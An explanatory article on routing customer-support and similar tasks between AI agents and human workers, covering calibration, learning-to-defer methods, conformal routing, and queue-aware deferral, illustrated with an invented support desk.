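# Routing work between AI and human workers on shared task platforms

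## What does it mean to route work between AI and people?

Routing means deciding who does a piece of work when more than one worker could do it. Employers have long made such decisions about their staff, as when a call centre puts French speakers on the French line. Now one of the workers may be an AI system able to finish the job alone. A customer who writes to a retailer about a missing parcel may get an answer from software, from a person, or from software first and a person afterwards. Someone or something has to choose among these for every message, and the volume can be very large. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Taobao, the main shopping site of the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 support workers in 2024 and up to a million chats a day during big sales.

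### The vocabulary

A task platform takes in tasks and assigns each to one of several workers, here both AI agents and people. The usual example is a customer-support desk. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) give two others in *Learning When to Automate*: a company IT helpdesk, where software fixes routine access problems and technicians take the complicated faults, and fraud screening, where software clears ordinary transactions and analysts review the doubtful ones.

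An AI agent is an AI system that carries a task through several steps by itself. Given a complaint about a late parcel, it might look up the order, check the courier's record, issue a refund and write to the customer. Usage varies. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), no agreed definition exists, and the company settled for any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher bar, which includes making plans and working with little or no human oversight. An AI that a person watches closely would pass Anthropic's test and might fail the Singapore one. (Call centres also call their human staff "agents", so the bare word is best avoided.)

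The router is whatever decides who does a task. It can be a rule, a trained model, a manager or an AI agent. A single rule, such as "Anything that mentions a stolen card goes to a person", is a crude but complete router. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls the router the rejector, and *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) calls it the orchestrator.

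Deferral means sending a task to a person instead of accepting the AI's answer. For example, after the AI drafts a reply to a billing question, the router might hold the draft back and put the question in a human queue. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish deferral from abstaining, where the system gives no answer, and from passing the task to another model, such as a bigger one that costs more to run. Researchers in the field called learning to defer train systems to choose between the AI and the person for each task.

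Escalation means handing a task to a person after the AI has begun it. For example, a person might take over a chat when the AI has exchanged six messages with a customer about a broken kettle and cannot settle the claim. Escalation overlaps with deferral, since an AI that has drafted an answer has in some sense begun the task. In practice, escalation leaves the person with a half-finished conversation, sometimes with an angry customer, whereas after a deferral the customer may have seen nothing yet.

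Confidence is a number that estimates how likely the AI's answer is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to get it. One is to read it from the model's internal probabilities, which sellers of commercial models often keep hidden, and the other is to ask the model to state a percentage. Another way, the leading example in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), is to ask the same question several times and count the matching answers, with more matches indicating higher confidence. The simplest router compares the number with a threshold, say 90%, and defers whatever falls below it.

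That threshold can be taken at face value only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. If only 55% of them are right, the AI is overconfident, and a router that relies on its confidence will let bad answers through. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a grouping of the tasks, where confidence has to equal average accuracy within each group. The grouping matters a good deal for routing because an AI that gets 90% of all tickets right and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated across the full set, yet its confidence doesn't help a router separate easy tickets from hard ones.

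Measured calibration varies between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and had the models state a probability with every answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse. The paper's headline finding, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds, because the two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103 after rounding, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

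Newer models seem better calibrated, at least on one narrow task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the June 2026 models were overconfident, by as much as 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, was off by 0.1 points.

The last term is the cost of an error, the loss that follows when a worker gets a task wrong. A wrong delivery date requires an apology and a second message, while wrongly dismissing a fraud complaint can cost a customer a month's wages. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) name two properties of a task that affect this cost: its criticality (how bad failure would be) and its reversibility (whether anyone can undo the result). An email, for example, can be changed or deleted until it is sent. Saketos and colleagues' model assigns one cost to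 letting a wrong AI answer through and another to calling on a person. Depending on these costs, a 70% chance of being right can be good enough for one task and far too low for another.

### Three arrangements that look alike

Most writing about people and AI working together covers at least three arrangements, only one of which involves routing in the strict sense.

In the first, the AI advises a person who does the work. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a clear example on Taobao. At the start of an after-sales chat, an AI assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the human worker could adopt, edit or ignore. A person handled every chat in the experiment, so nobody had to decide whether a person or the AI should take it.

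In the second, either the AI or the person handles each task alone. In content moderation, an example from Nalisnick and colleagues, a model usually catches the posts that plainly break the rules, and the ambiguous ones go to a person who can bring cultural context and common sense. A router controls this division of work.

In the third, the AI does the task while a person supervises. Alibaba tried this too, in the August 2024 experiment that Wang and colleagues report. An AI agent conducted some of the chats itself, and each of those chats had a designated worker who could watch it and step in, and who was responsible for its completion.

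You can quickly tell advice from supervision by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The customer gets no reply under advice, but gets the AI's reply under supervision. Some cases are harder to classify. In an example from Punzi and colleagues, a dermatologist sees a skin image with the AI's reading and accepts or rejects that reading. They call this human oversight, though by the do-nothing test it is closer to advice. In their version of divided work, the orchestrator gives each image to either the AI or the dermatologist to diagnose alone. Nalisnick and colleagues describe another set-up, in which a person and a model both judge every case and a formula combines their verdicts. Astronomers have found supernovae this way, with volunteers and a neural network classifying the same images. This set-up saves no human time, since a person still has to look at every case.

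Evidence about one arrangement does not carry over to another. On Taobao, average customer ratings rose when the AI drafted replies for human workers, but fell for the chats that the AI conducted under supervision. The two experiments tested different systems on different mixes of chats, so their results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to be wary of the general claim that "AI improves customer service".

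Supervision becomes routing when a person takes over a task from the AI. In the supervised Taobao chats, monitoring software flagged conversations that seemed likely to fail, and workers could also take over on their own judgment. In both cases, the worker then finished the chat. The handoff came later than it would have if a router had assigned each chat at the start.

### When the decision happens

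The earliest point at which a task can be routed is on arrival, when a person or system sorts it by type and assigns it before any AI has tried it. Alibaba's deployment classed each incoming chat as AI-eligible (a standard problem) or AI-ineligible, and less than 10% of chats were eligible at the time. Sorting by type takes little work and is easy to explain, but it misses differences within a type. For example, "Where is my order?" may come from a customer whose parcel is a day late or from one whose parcel was stolen.

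A platform can instead let the AI try first and decide afterwards whether to involve a person. In Saketos and colleagues' design, the AI produces an answer, and the router releases it or defers the task based only on the answer's confidence level. In Montanari and colleagues' design, every task goes to a chatbot first, and those it fails to resolve join a queue for human workers. This requires no confidence score, but failures must be noticed, because a customer who receives the wrong refund without realizing it won't join the queue.

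AI models have a poor record of judging whether an attempt at a long task succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took 100 programming tasks and had AI models estimate whether an agent built on the same model had succeeded. When reviewing finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the work was correct. Across all three models and every way of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, so a router that accepted work at that threshold would have let through most of the failures. Stronger models have appeared since that February 2026 study, so the exact gap between estimated and actual success is probably out of date.

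Routing can also happen mid-task, and the person need not take over the whole job. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a support agent that finds, partway through a request, that the customer has two active orders but has mentioned cancelling only one. The agent sends a person a single question with a set of possible answers and a default in case nobody replies in time, then finishes the task. If there is too little evidence for that, it can decline to answer and escalate. Something similar already happens in software work, where Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though the company cautions that these may not be the right moments to stop. People also interrupt Claude Code themselves, new users in about 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%.

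An AI agent's own confidence is probably a poor trigger for a mid-task handover. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated 77% confidence on average but succeeded only 31% of the time. If overconfidence were the only problem, an operator could correct for it by adjusting the confidence level that triggers a handover. But the models Kaddour and colleagues studied grew less confident as they worked by about the same amount whether they were heading for success or failure, and no threshold can separate two groups with the same scores.

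A customer's request for a person overrides any estimate of who would do better, so the ticket goes to a human even if the AI is nearly certain to get the answer right. In a survey by the consultancy Gartner (2026), 87% of customers said that companies using generative AI for service must provide access to a person. California has made this a legal duty for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer a customer-service chatbot (Faisal, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, these companies must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

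Finally, the AI agent may itself be the router and hire a person for work it cannot do, such as collecting the keys for a house move it is arranging. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation from AI to human as deserving as much attention as the more familiar reverse. A marketplace built for this purpose opened in February 2026 and within two weeks reported 539,000 registered workers, a figure repeated in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Registering doesn't commit anyone to work, so the figure is weak evidence of how much work AI agents have bought.

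### An invented support desk

These choices are easier to compare in a small example with invented numbers. A support desk receives 1,000 tickets a day, of three types.

| Ticket type | Tickets per day | AI right | Person right | Human time per ticket | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: order status | 600 | 98% | 97% | 4 minutes | $20 |
| B: billing disputes | 300 | 85% | 93% | 10 minutes | $100 |
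| C: fraud complaints | 100 | 60% | 80% | 30 minutes | $200 |

Human time costs $30 an hour. AI time counts as free, which makes the AI look slightly better than it should; Montanari and colleagues' model includes a cost for it. An error costs the same whoever makes it. People at this desk also make mistakes, whereas the experts in Saketos and colleagues' model are always right.

The percentages are averages over each type. The 300 billing disputes will include simple double charges, which the AI almost never gets wrong, and complicated cases with three partial refunds and a cancelled card, where it does little better than guessing. A router that sorts only by type has to treat them all the same way.

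## How should a router decide which tasks go to a person?

The oldest rule uses only the AI's confidence. In 1970 C. K. Chow studied when a pattern-recognition system should give no answer rather than risk a wrong one. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, restate the resulting rule. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

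On the support desk, c is the cost of a person's time divided by the cost of an error. A billing dispute takes $5 of human time and an error costs $100, so c is 0.05. The AI's reply should therefore go out only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right. The AI averages 85% on billing disputes, so a router that sorts by task type would send them all to people.

Chow's rule is the right one if abstaining always carries the same penalty. But on a task platform, a person answers when the model abstains, and that person may also be wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the detector's uncertain answer.

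### Counting the person's mistakes

Madras and colleagues therefore charge the router for the person's errors as well as the AI's. Let s be 1 when the router defers a task and 0 when it keeps the AI's answer. The deferral loss on that task is

(1 − s) × (loss from the AI's answer) + s × (loss from the person's answer + γ)

where γ is a fixed charge for asking. The older approach has a constant in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every task, as it is for someone who is never wrong. Saketos and colleagues assume such experts, which is why a confidence threshold is all their router needs.

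If every error costs 1 and asking is free, Mozannar and Sontag show, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely as the AI to be right on the task in hand. A charge for asking raises the bar:

defer if P(person right on this task) − k > P(AI right on this task)

Here k is the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error, the same ratio as Chow's c. If the person's probability is 1, the rule reduces to Chow's.

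Multiplying through by the cost of an error turns the rule into a comparison of expected costs, which is easier to follow in dollars. For the support desk it comes out like this:

| Ticket type | AI: expected errors | Person: time | Person: expected errors | Person: total | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: order status | $0.40 | $2.00 | $0.60 | $2.60 | AI |
| B: billing disputes | $15.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 | $12.00 | Person |
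| C: fraud complaints | $80.00 | $15.00 | $40.00 | $55.00 | Person |

So types B and C go to people. People should handle every fraud complaint even though they get one in five wrong, because the AI gets two in five wrong and each error costs $200. With this assignment, the expected cost of the day's tickets is $9,340, compared with $12,740 if the AI handled everything and $10,660 if people did.

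The more accurate worker is also the cheaper one in this table, but a different error cost can change that. Suppose an error on a billing dispute costs $50 instead of $100. The AI's expected cost falls to $7.50, while the person's falls only to $8.50 because it still includes $5 of time. The AI should now get the disputes, even though it is right 85% of the time and people are right 93% of the time. Chow's rule wrongly still sends them to people, because c is now 0.10, which puts the threshold at 90%, above the AI's accuracy. The two workers' expected costs are equal when an error costs $62.50, so a manager needs to know whether a billing error costs more or less than that to decide who should handle the disputes.

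The rule applies to single tasks as well as to whole types. Suppose 225 of the 300 disputes are simple double charges, on which the AI is right 97% of the time and a person 95%. The other 75 are more complicated, and on those the AI is right 49% of the time and a person 87%. The averages are still 85% and 93%. A simple dispute costs $3 with the AI and $10 with a person, while a complicated one costs $51 with the AI and $18 with a person. A router that could distinguish the two kinds would cut the daily cost of billing disputes from $3,600 to $2,025, and people would handle 75 disputes a day instead of 300.

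### Training on a substitute

The router has to estimate from past tickets how likely a person is to get a new ticket right. Training a neural network to minimize the deferral loss on those tickets directly is difficult, because training relies on measuring how the loss changes when the network's weights change slightly. The deferral loss counts errors, so it has no useful slope. Most small changes to the weights flip no decision and leave the count the same, but occasionally one flips a decision and the count jumps.

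Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the real one. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the model gives a score to every possible answer and one more to the option "defer". A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into shares q that add up to 1. For a past task whose right answer was y and on which the person answered m, the surrogate loss is

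−log q(y) − [m = y] × log q(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The term −log q is close to 0 when a share is close to 1 and grows as the share shrinks. When the person was wrong, then, training simply raises the share of the right answer. When the person was right, training raises two shares at once, and they compete because the total is fixed.

With unlimited data, picking the option with the largest share is the optimal rule when asking a person is free. Suppose the AI's best answer to a ticket has an 85% chance of being right and the person has a 93% chance. The best answer gets a share of 0.85/1.93, or 0.44, and "defer" gets 0.93/1.93, or 0.48. Because the denominators match, the bigger share belongs to the worker more likely to be right. To include a charge for asking, later versions replace the bracket with one minus the cost of deferring.

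This property, called Bayes-consistency, means that minimizing the surrogate also minimizes the real loss. It assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but a real model can represent only some of them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, discuss a guarantee for these limited models. If some model of the chosen kind would make no errors as part of the team, minimizing the surrogate must find one that makes none. The 2020 loss lacks this guarantee, but Mao and colleagues construct losses that have it and are also Bayes-consistent.

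Some guarantees also cover training that stops short of the minimum. For the surrogate above, *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) proves that the router's excess error rate is at most 2√2 times the square root of the excess surrogate loss, provided the model is rich enough. To guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the best possible, training would have to bring the surrogate loss within 0.0000125 of its minimum. The bound covers the worst case, so a router may do well long before that, but an operator can't use the theorem to check whether it has.

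Consistency also applies only to the decisions, not to the probabilities that someone might read off the model. In the 2020 loss, a defer share of q corresponds to a person who is right with probability q/(1 − q). A half-trained model can produce a share of 0.6, which would imply a 150% chance of being right. This is a drawback for a desk that wants to use the probabilities to compare costs in dollars.

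### Training the AI and the router together

Mozannar and Sontag base their case for training the AI and the router together on a small example. The data fall into two groups, and the AI can only separate right from wrong answers with a straight line. The person makes no mistakes on the larger group. Training the AI alone produces a single line for both groups that fits neither. If the AI and the router are trained together, the router can send the larger group to the person and the AI can fit the smaller one well.

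The benefit depends on the AI being unable to do everything well and on someone being able to retrain it. A support desk that rents a large model usually can't retrain it to cover its own staff's weak spots. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) analyse this situation as two-stage deferral, in which the AI stays fixed and only the router learns. The AI becomes one more worker the router can choose. Each worker has a penalty on each past task, and the router learns to pick the worker with the lowest penalty. This version probably suits free-text work better, because it requires a judgement of how good each worker's reply was, whereas the joint version above needs a fixed list of possible answers.

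Researchers disagree about whether a learned router beats a plain confidence threshold. Mao and colleagues (2024) treat the question as settled in favour of learning. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) came to the opposite view in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, after tests on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared two learned methods with five that estimate the AI's uncertainty and defer an image to a doctor when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They measured accuracy on the images the AI kept, averaged over diseased and healthy eyes. If a method defers the right images, this accuracy should rise as more of them go to the doctor.

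It did rise for three of the five uncertainty methods. For the two learned methods, it rose at first, then fell after about 15% of images had gone to the doctor in one case and about 40% in the other. One learned method relied on a shortcut and mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have classified them correctly. For both, a slight change in the penalty for deferring could also produce a very different deferral rate. The threshold methods had a milder form of this problem because most of their uncertainty scores were close to zero.

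This is decent evidence against those two methods, but it doesn't test what learning to defer was invented to do, which is to account for the doctor's errors as well as the AI's. The experiment didn't use any doctor's answers. Both learned methods used a fixed penalty for deferring, so they were solving Chow's problem, which depends only on when the AI is likely to be wrong. A threshold on the AI's uncertainty should do well at that, but it can't identify the cases where the doctor would do worse than the AI.

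### Choosing among several people

When several people are available, the router compares the AI with the best of them for the task and sends the task to that person only if they do better than the AI. Who is best depends partly on fees. Suppose the support desk also employs a fraud specialist at $60 an hour, twice the normal wage, who gets 90% of fraud complaints right in the usual 30 minutes. A complaint then costs $30 in time and $20 in expected errors, for a total of $50, compared with $55 for the ordinary worker. On a billing dispute, the same specialist would cost $17 if no more accurate than anyone else, which is more than even the AI would cost.

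Training gets harder as the list of people grows. The natural extension of the 2020 loss adds a term for every person who got a past task right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that a task six of eight people got right then counts seven times as much in training as it would for an AI trained alone. Tasks that nearly everyone gets right tend to be easy, so training gives the most weight to the tasks where routing matters least.

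One published fix rewards only one correct person per task, the one who already has the highest score. But each time a generalist and a specialist are both right and the generalist's score is slightly higher, training lowers the specialist's score. In a simulation of this situation, the router never picked the specialist for tasks that both could do.

Montreuil and colleagues propose a router in which the AI and the people no longer compete for shares. One part of the model estimates the probability of each answer, and a separate yes-or-no estimator for each person predicts whether that person will be right. In the same simulation, this router chose the specialist 99.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, it got 91.9% right with 32 simulated experts, compared with 78.3% for an older method whose AI had deteriorated during joint training.

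The gain over using no experts was much smaller, since an AI trained alone on the same photographs scored 90.8%. On a second dataset, about types of forest, the experts were other models. The full system scored 93.4% and its own classifier scored 94.1%, so deferring seems to have made the system slightly worse. Much of the progress in this line of work consists of fixing problems that earlier training methods caused.

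### Routing from track records

In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) replace the trained router with conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. The operator picks an acceptable miss rate, say 1%, and sets aside about 1,000 tasks with known answers. The operator then checks how low the right answer's score sometimes falls on those tasks, and sets the cutoff for including an answer low enough that the sets contain the right one 99% of the time. This guarantee holds on average, as long as new tasks resemble the ones set aside.

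If the set contains one answer, the system accepts it. If several remain, the task goes to the person with the best record of telling those answers apart. At a support desk, a ticket that might involve either a duplicate charge or an unauthorized payment would go to whoever has confused the two least often, even if that person is mediocre at handling other kinds of tickets.

Bary and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by 2,571 people, who each labelled 200. One model was right 92.4% of the time alone, and the combined system reached 99.6%. Picking the most accurate available person for each image, with hindsight, gave 98.95%. On a second set of images, the model alone scored 99.1%, and consulting people on about four images in 200 raised the average to 99.4%, a gain of about half an image per 200. All these results use whichever miss rate scored best, so an operator who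 has to choose one in advance would probably get slightly lower accuracy.

The paper's headline figure, up to 11 times less work for the experts, refers to the number of images per person consulted. That number fell from 49 to about four because the method spread the images over many more people. Total human work fell by 37% in the 99.6% result, where people still labelled 5,645 of 9,000 test images.

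The method is also limited because it assumes that a person is equally good at all tasks with the same right answer. A learned router can detect finer differences, such as when a moderator judges hate speech well in one dialect and poorly in another.

Conformal prediction can also show when the router itself is unsure. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the router return "AI", "person" or both, where "both" means that the evidence doesn't settle who would do better. They report safer decisions on tasks from image recognition to hate speech detection. When the router returns both, a support desk might send fraud complaints to a person and order queries to the AI, since a mistake on a fraud complaint does much more harm.

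### Information that the AI lacks

A person who knows something that isn't in the ticket can do better than an AI that is perfectly calibrated and extracts everything the ticket has to offer. Nalisnick and colleagues treat such extra information as the reason a person can outperform even an ideal model. It also limits how well any router can work, because the router usually has only the ticket too.

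Suppose a platform has 100 refund disputes that look identical to its AI, and the customer is owed money in 60 of them. The AI recommends a refund every time with 60% confidence, which matches its accuracy. A support worker can also open the payment company's log. The worker is right 95% of the time in the half of disputes where the log shows what happened, and 45% of the time in the other half, where the log is empty and the worker has to guess. That averages 70%, so a router without access to the log does best by sending all 100 disputes to workers, for an expected 70 correct decisions. A router with access could send workers only the 50 disputes with log entries and leave the rest to the AI, for an expected 77.5.

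Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router makes the best choices only if it can sort tasks finely enough to separate those the person does better from those the AI does better. Subtler expertise requires finer sorting. In the extreme case, the router would have to contain so much of the person's knowledge that the person might no longer be needed.

The other way to close the gap is to buy the missing information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the router chooses a worker and can also buy an extra source for that worker to consult. A source is worth buying when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. Suppose a $10 identity report raised accuracy on fraud complaints from 80% to 90% for a person and from 60% to 85% for the AI. Including the fee, the person's cost per complaint would fall from $55 to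 $45 and the AI's from $80 to $40. The router would then send fraud complaints to the AI, even though they are the clearest case for human handling in the table above.

Their paper also gives an example of an inconsistent surrogate. Worker 1 costs 0.10 without a report and 0.90 with one, while worker 2 costs 0.20 either way, so the right choice is worker 1 without a report. A plausible surrogate multiplies one smooth loss for choosing the worker by another for choosing the report. With exponential losses, minimizing it ranks each worker by twice the square root of the product of the two costs (lower is better), which is 0.60 for worker 1 and 0.40 for worker 2. The trained router therefore picks worker 2, because worker 1's high cost with a report counts against it even though the right choice doesn't use a report.

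### Thin records, new staff and new tasks

A router estimates people's accuracy from records of their past answers, which are often sparse. When an error costs $100, a person should get billing disputes only if they are right more than 90% of the time, because at 90% the person and the AI both cost $15 per dispute. If a manager checks 100 of one worker's past disputes and finds 93 right, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the worker's true rate could easily be below 90%. Checking 1,000 disputes shrinks the margin to 1.6 points, but few employers will pay for that many checks on every worker.

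Bary and colleagues report that published methods have needed from 700 to 179,200 labelled examples. Their own method needs fewer but still depends on them. In one test, when it had only about 150 examples per person, its accuracy fell below that of picking the best person in hindsight, a standard no real platform could meet.

Researchers often simulate human decisions because real ones are hard to obtain. *FiFAR* (2023), a dataset for research on reviewing fraud alerts, contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts. Madras and colleagues also used partly synthetic data for this reason. Simulation lets researchers vary the experts' skill and fairly test whether an algorithm works as designed, but it can't show whether real analysts make the same kinds of mistakes as the simulated ones.

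Staff also change, and a router trained on an experienced employee will keep sending billing disputes to that person's replacement. If the replacement gets 82% of them right, each dispute costs $23, compared with $15 for the AI. With conformal routing, an operator can add or remove people without retraining, given some record of their work. Bary and colleagues also describe learned routers that assess a newcomer from a small sample of answers, but these need full retraining whenever the AI model changes, which is a serious limitation when vendors release new models every few months. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues leave missing and changing experts to future work.

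The hardest assumption to maintain is that future tasks will resemble past ones. Suppose a courier redesigns its tracking records and the AI's accuracy on order-status tickets falls from 98% to 80%. Each ticket now costs $4 with the AI and still $2.60 with a person, so all 600 should go to people. A router trained on last month's tickets keeps sending them to the AI, which loses $840 a day. The AI's confidence may not fall with its accuracy, and corrections may be slow to arrive because the desk learns the right answer mainly for tickets that people have handled.

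Wundram and Baumgartner tested a mild form of this by adding blur and visual noise to their eye images. Blur did little harm. Under noise, one of the learned methods got worse at every deferral rate, meaning it handed over images the AI would have classified correctly and kept ones the AI got wrong. Only two of the five uncertainty methods still worked as they should, and one of those produced scores too small to set a threshold on. They also tried real photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, but none of the AI models could classify these acceptably, so the researchers dropped the comparison of deferral methods.

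A separate check for unfamiliar tasks can catch some of these failures. The design in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) compares each new task with the training data and sends it to a person if it looks too different. The cut-off needs tuning, since the AI may still do better than the person on tasks that are only slightly unusual. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue for switching between deferral policies according to how uncertain the system is, and report better results than earlier methods in fraud detection. Either approach can overload the staff, because unfamiliar tasks tend to arrive together. The morning after the courier's redesign, a strict check would send all 600 order-status tickets to people, on top of the 400 they already had.

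## What changes when human time is scarce?

On an ordinary day, the support desk's 300 billing disputes take 50 hours of human time and its 100 fraud complaints take another 50. A desk with 100 staff hours could just about handle them. The 600 order-status tickets from the courier's redesign would add 40 hours, so some customers would have to wait. The rule of comparing expected costs doesn't account for this shortage, because it puts the human time for a billing dispute at $5 whether the queue is empty or 200 tickets long.

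A ticket that joins a busy queue adds more than the cost of its own wait because it delays the tickets that arrive after it. Suppose the staff clear six tickets an hour, and each hour that a customer waits costs the desk $3 in goodwill and repeat messages. A new ticket with five ahead of it takes an hour to clear, which costs $3. If nobody else joins the queue, that is the whole cost. But if five more tickets join every hour, the queue shrinks by only one an hour and takes about six hours to empty. The new ticket makes the queue one ticket longer for all that time, so it costs $18, including $15 from delays to later customers.

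### A price for each place in the queue

Saketos and colleagues build this delay into the deferral rule. In their October 2026 model, time runs in rounds, and at most one question arrives in each. Besides the AI's confidence level, the router now sees the number of questions already waiting. Deferred questions join the experts' queue, which has a maximum length. The cost of each round is

(holding cost × questions waiting) + (review cost, if the router defers) + (error cost, if it releases a wrong answer)

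and the best rule is

defer if error cost × P(AI wrong at this confidence level) > marginal cost of deferral

The marginal cost of deferring a question is the review cost plus the expected rise in all future costs from having one more question in the queue. The calculation works backwards from the cost of clearing whatever is left after the last round, and it accounts for the router's later decisions. Because the router will release more AI answers when the queue is longer, the marginal cost is somewhat lower than the $18 above, which assumed a fixed stream of arrivals. Saketos and colleagues prove that the marginal cost never falls as the queue grows, so each confidence level has a cut-off queue length beyond which the router releases the AI's answer.

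At the support desk, giving a billing dispute to a person instead of the AI saves $3, and giving a fraud complaint to a person saves $25. When the queue is empty and a place in it costs almost nothing, both types go to people. Billing disputes go to the AI once a place costs more than $3, and fraud complaints do once it costs more than $25. With five tickets an hour joining the queue, as above, a place costs $3 times the length of the queue, counting the new ticket. A billing dispute therefore goes to the AI if at least one ticket is ahead of it, and a fraud complaint does if at least eight are.

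The model treats all questions as equally long, but a fraud complaint takes three times as long as a dispute and so delays later customers more. Comparing savings per hour of human time is safer. These are $18 for disputes and $50 for fraud complaints, so fraud complaints still come first. The order changes if the router can pick out the 75 complicated disputes, on which the AI is right only 49% of the time. A person saves $33 on each of those in ten minutes, or $198 an hour, so they should come before the fraud complaints. If the desk has only 60 staff hours a day, taking all the fraud complaints first and then 60 disputes at random saves $2,680 a day compared with leaving everything to the AI. Taking the complicated disputes first and then 95 fraud complaints saves $4,850.

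Shortening the queue for human experts leads to more wrong answers. In one of Saketos and colleagues' simulations, raising the penalty for waiting 100-fold cut the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2. The share of questions that went to experts fell from 50% to 23%, and overall accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. The AI alone would have been 68% accurate.

### Learning only from the answers people check

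The rule requires the AI's accuracy at each confidence level, which is unknown when a system is new. The system can estimate it by comparing the AI's answers with the experts', but only for the questions it defers, because nobody checks the answers the router releases. This selective feedback is also delayed, because an expert's answer arrives only after the question has waited in the queue.

Selective feedback can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of fraud complaints, and the router estimates that accuracy by averaging the checked cases. There is a 13% chance that the AI gets the first four right. The estimate is then 100%, so the router releases every later answer unchecked and the estimate never changes. An unlucky streak does less damage because the router keeps deferring to experts, whose answers bring the estimate back up.

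Saketos and colleagues saw this failure when they simulated a router that used plain averages, running it 100 times on each of nine combinations of AI model and question set. In all nine, runs that deferred less tended to have higher losses, with correlations between −0.85 and −0.95. In one combination, the extra loss varied by chance from the equivalent of 11 wrong answers to 10,658.

Their algorithm, KL-PBD, replaces the average with a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the checked answers. If n answers have an average accuracy of ĥ, the estimate is the smallest q for which

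n × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T

Here T is the number of rounds, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as q moves away from ĥ. Over 100,000 rounds, ten right answers out of ten give an estimate of only 25%, and 100 out of 100 give 87%. With no checked answers the estimate is zero. A lucky streak of four therefore can't stop the checking. The router still weighs each deferral against the price of a place in the queue, so it checks less when the experts are busy. (Random audits of released answers would also break the loop.)

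This caution lasts longer with a better AI, because the router sends fewer of the AI's answers to the experts and so learns about the AI more slowly. Halfway through a 100,000-question run on school mathematics, KL-PBD had 9,901 checked answers from a weak model but only 2,649 from a stronger one. KL-PBD was still sending the experts some of the stronger model's answers that the best policy would have released.

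The paper's theorems concern regret, the extra cost compared with a router that knows the true accuracies from the start. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the deferral threshold, KL-PBD's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million roughly doubles it. In the worst case, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds produce about ten times the regret, and regret per round falls to about a tenth. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general. But the ideal router uses the same confidence levels, so if the confidence score is useless, a system can have low regret and still give many wrong answers.

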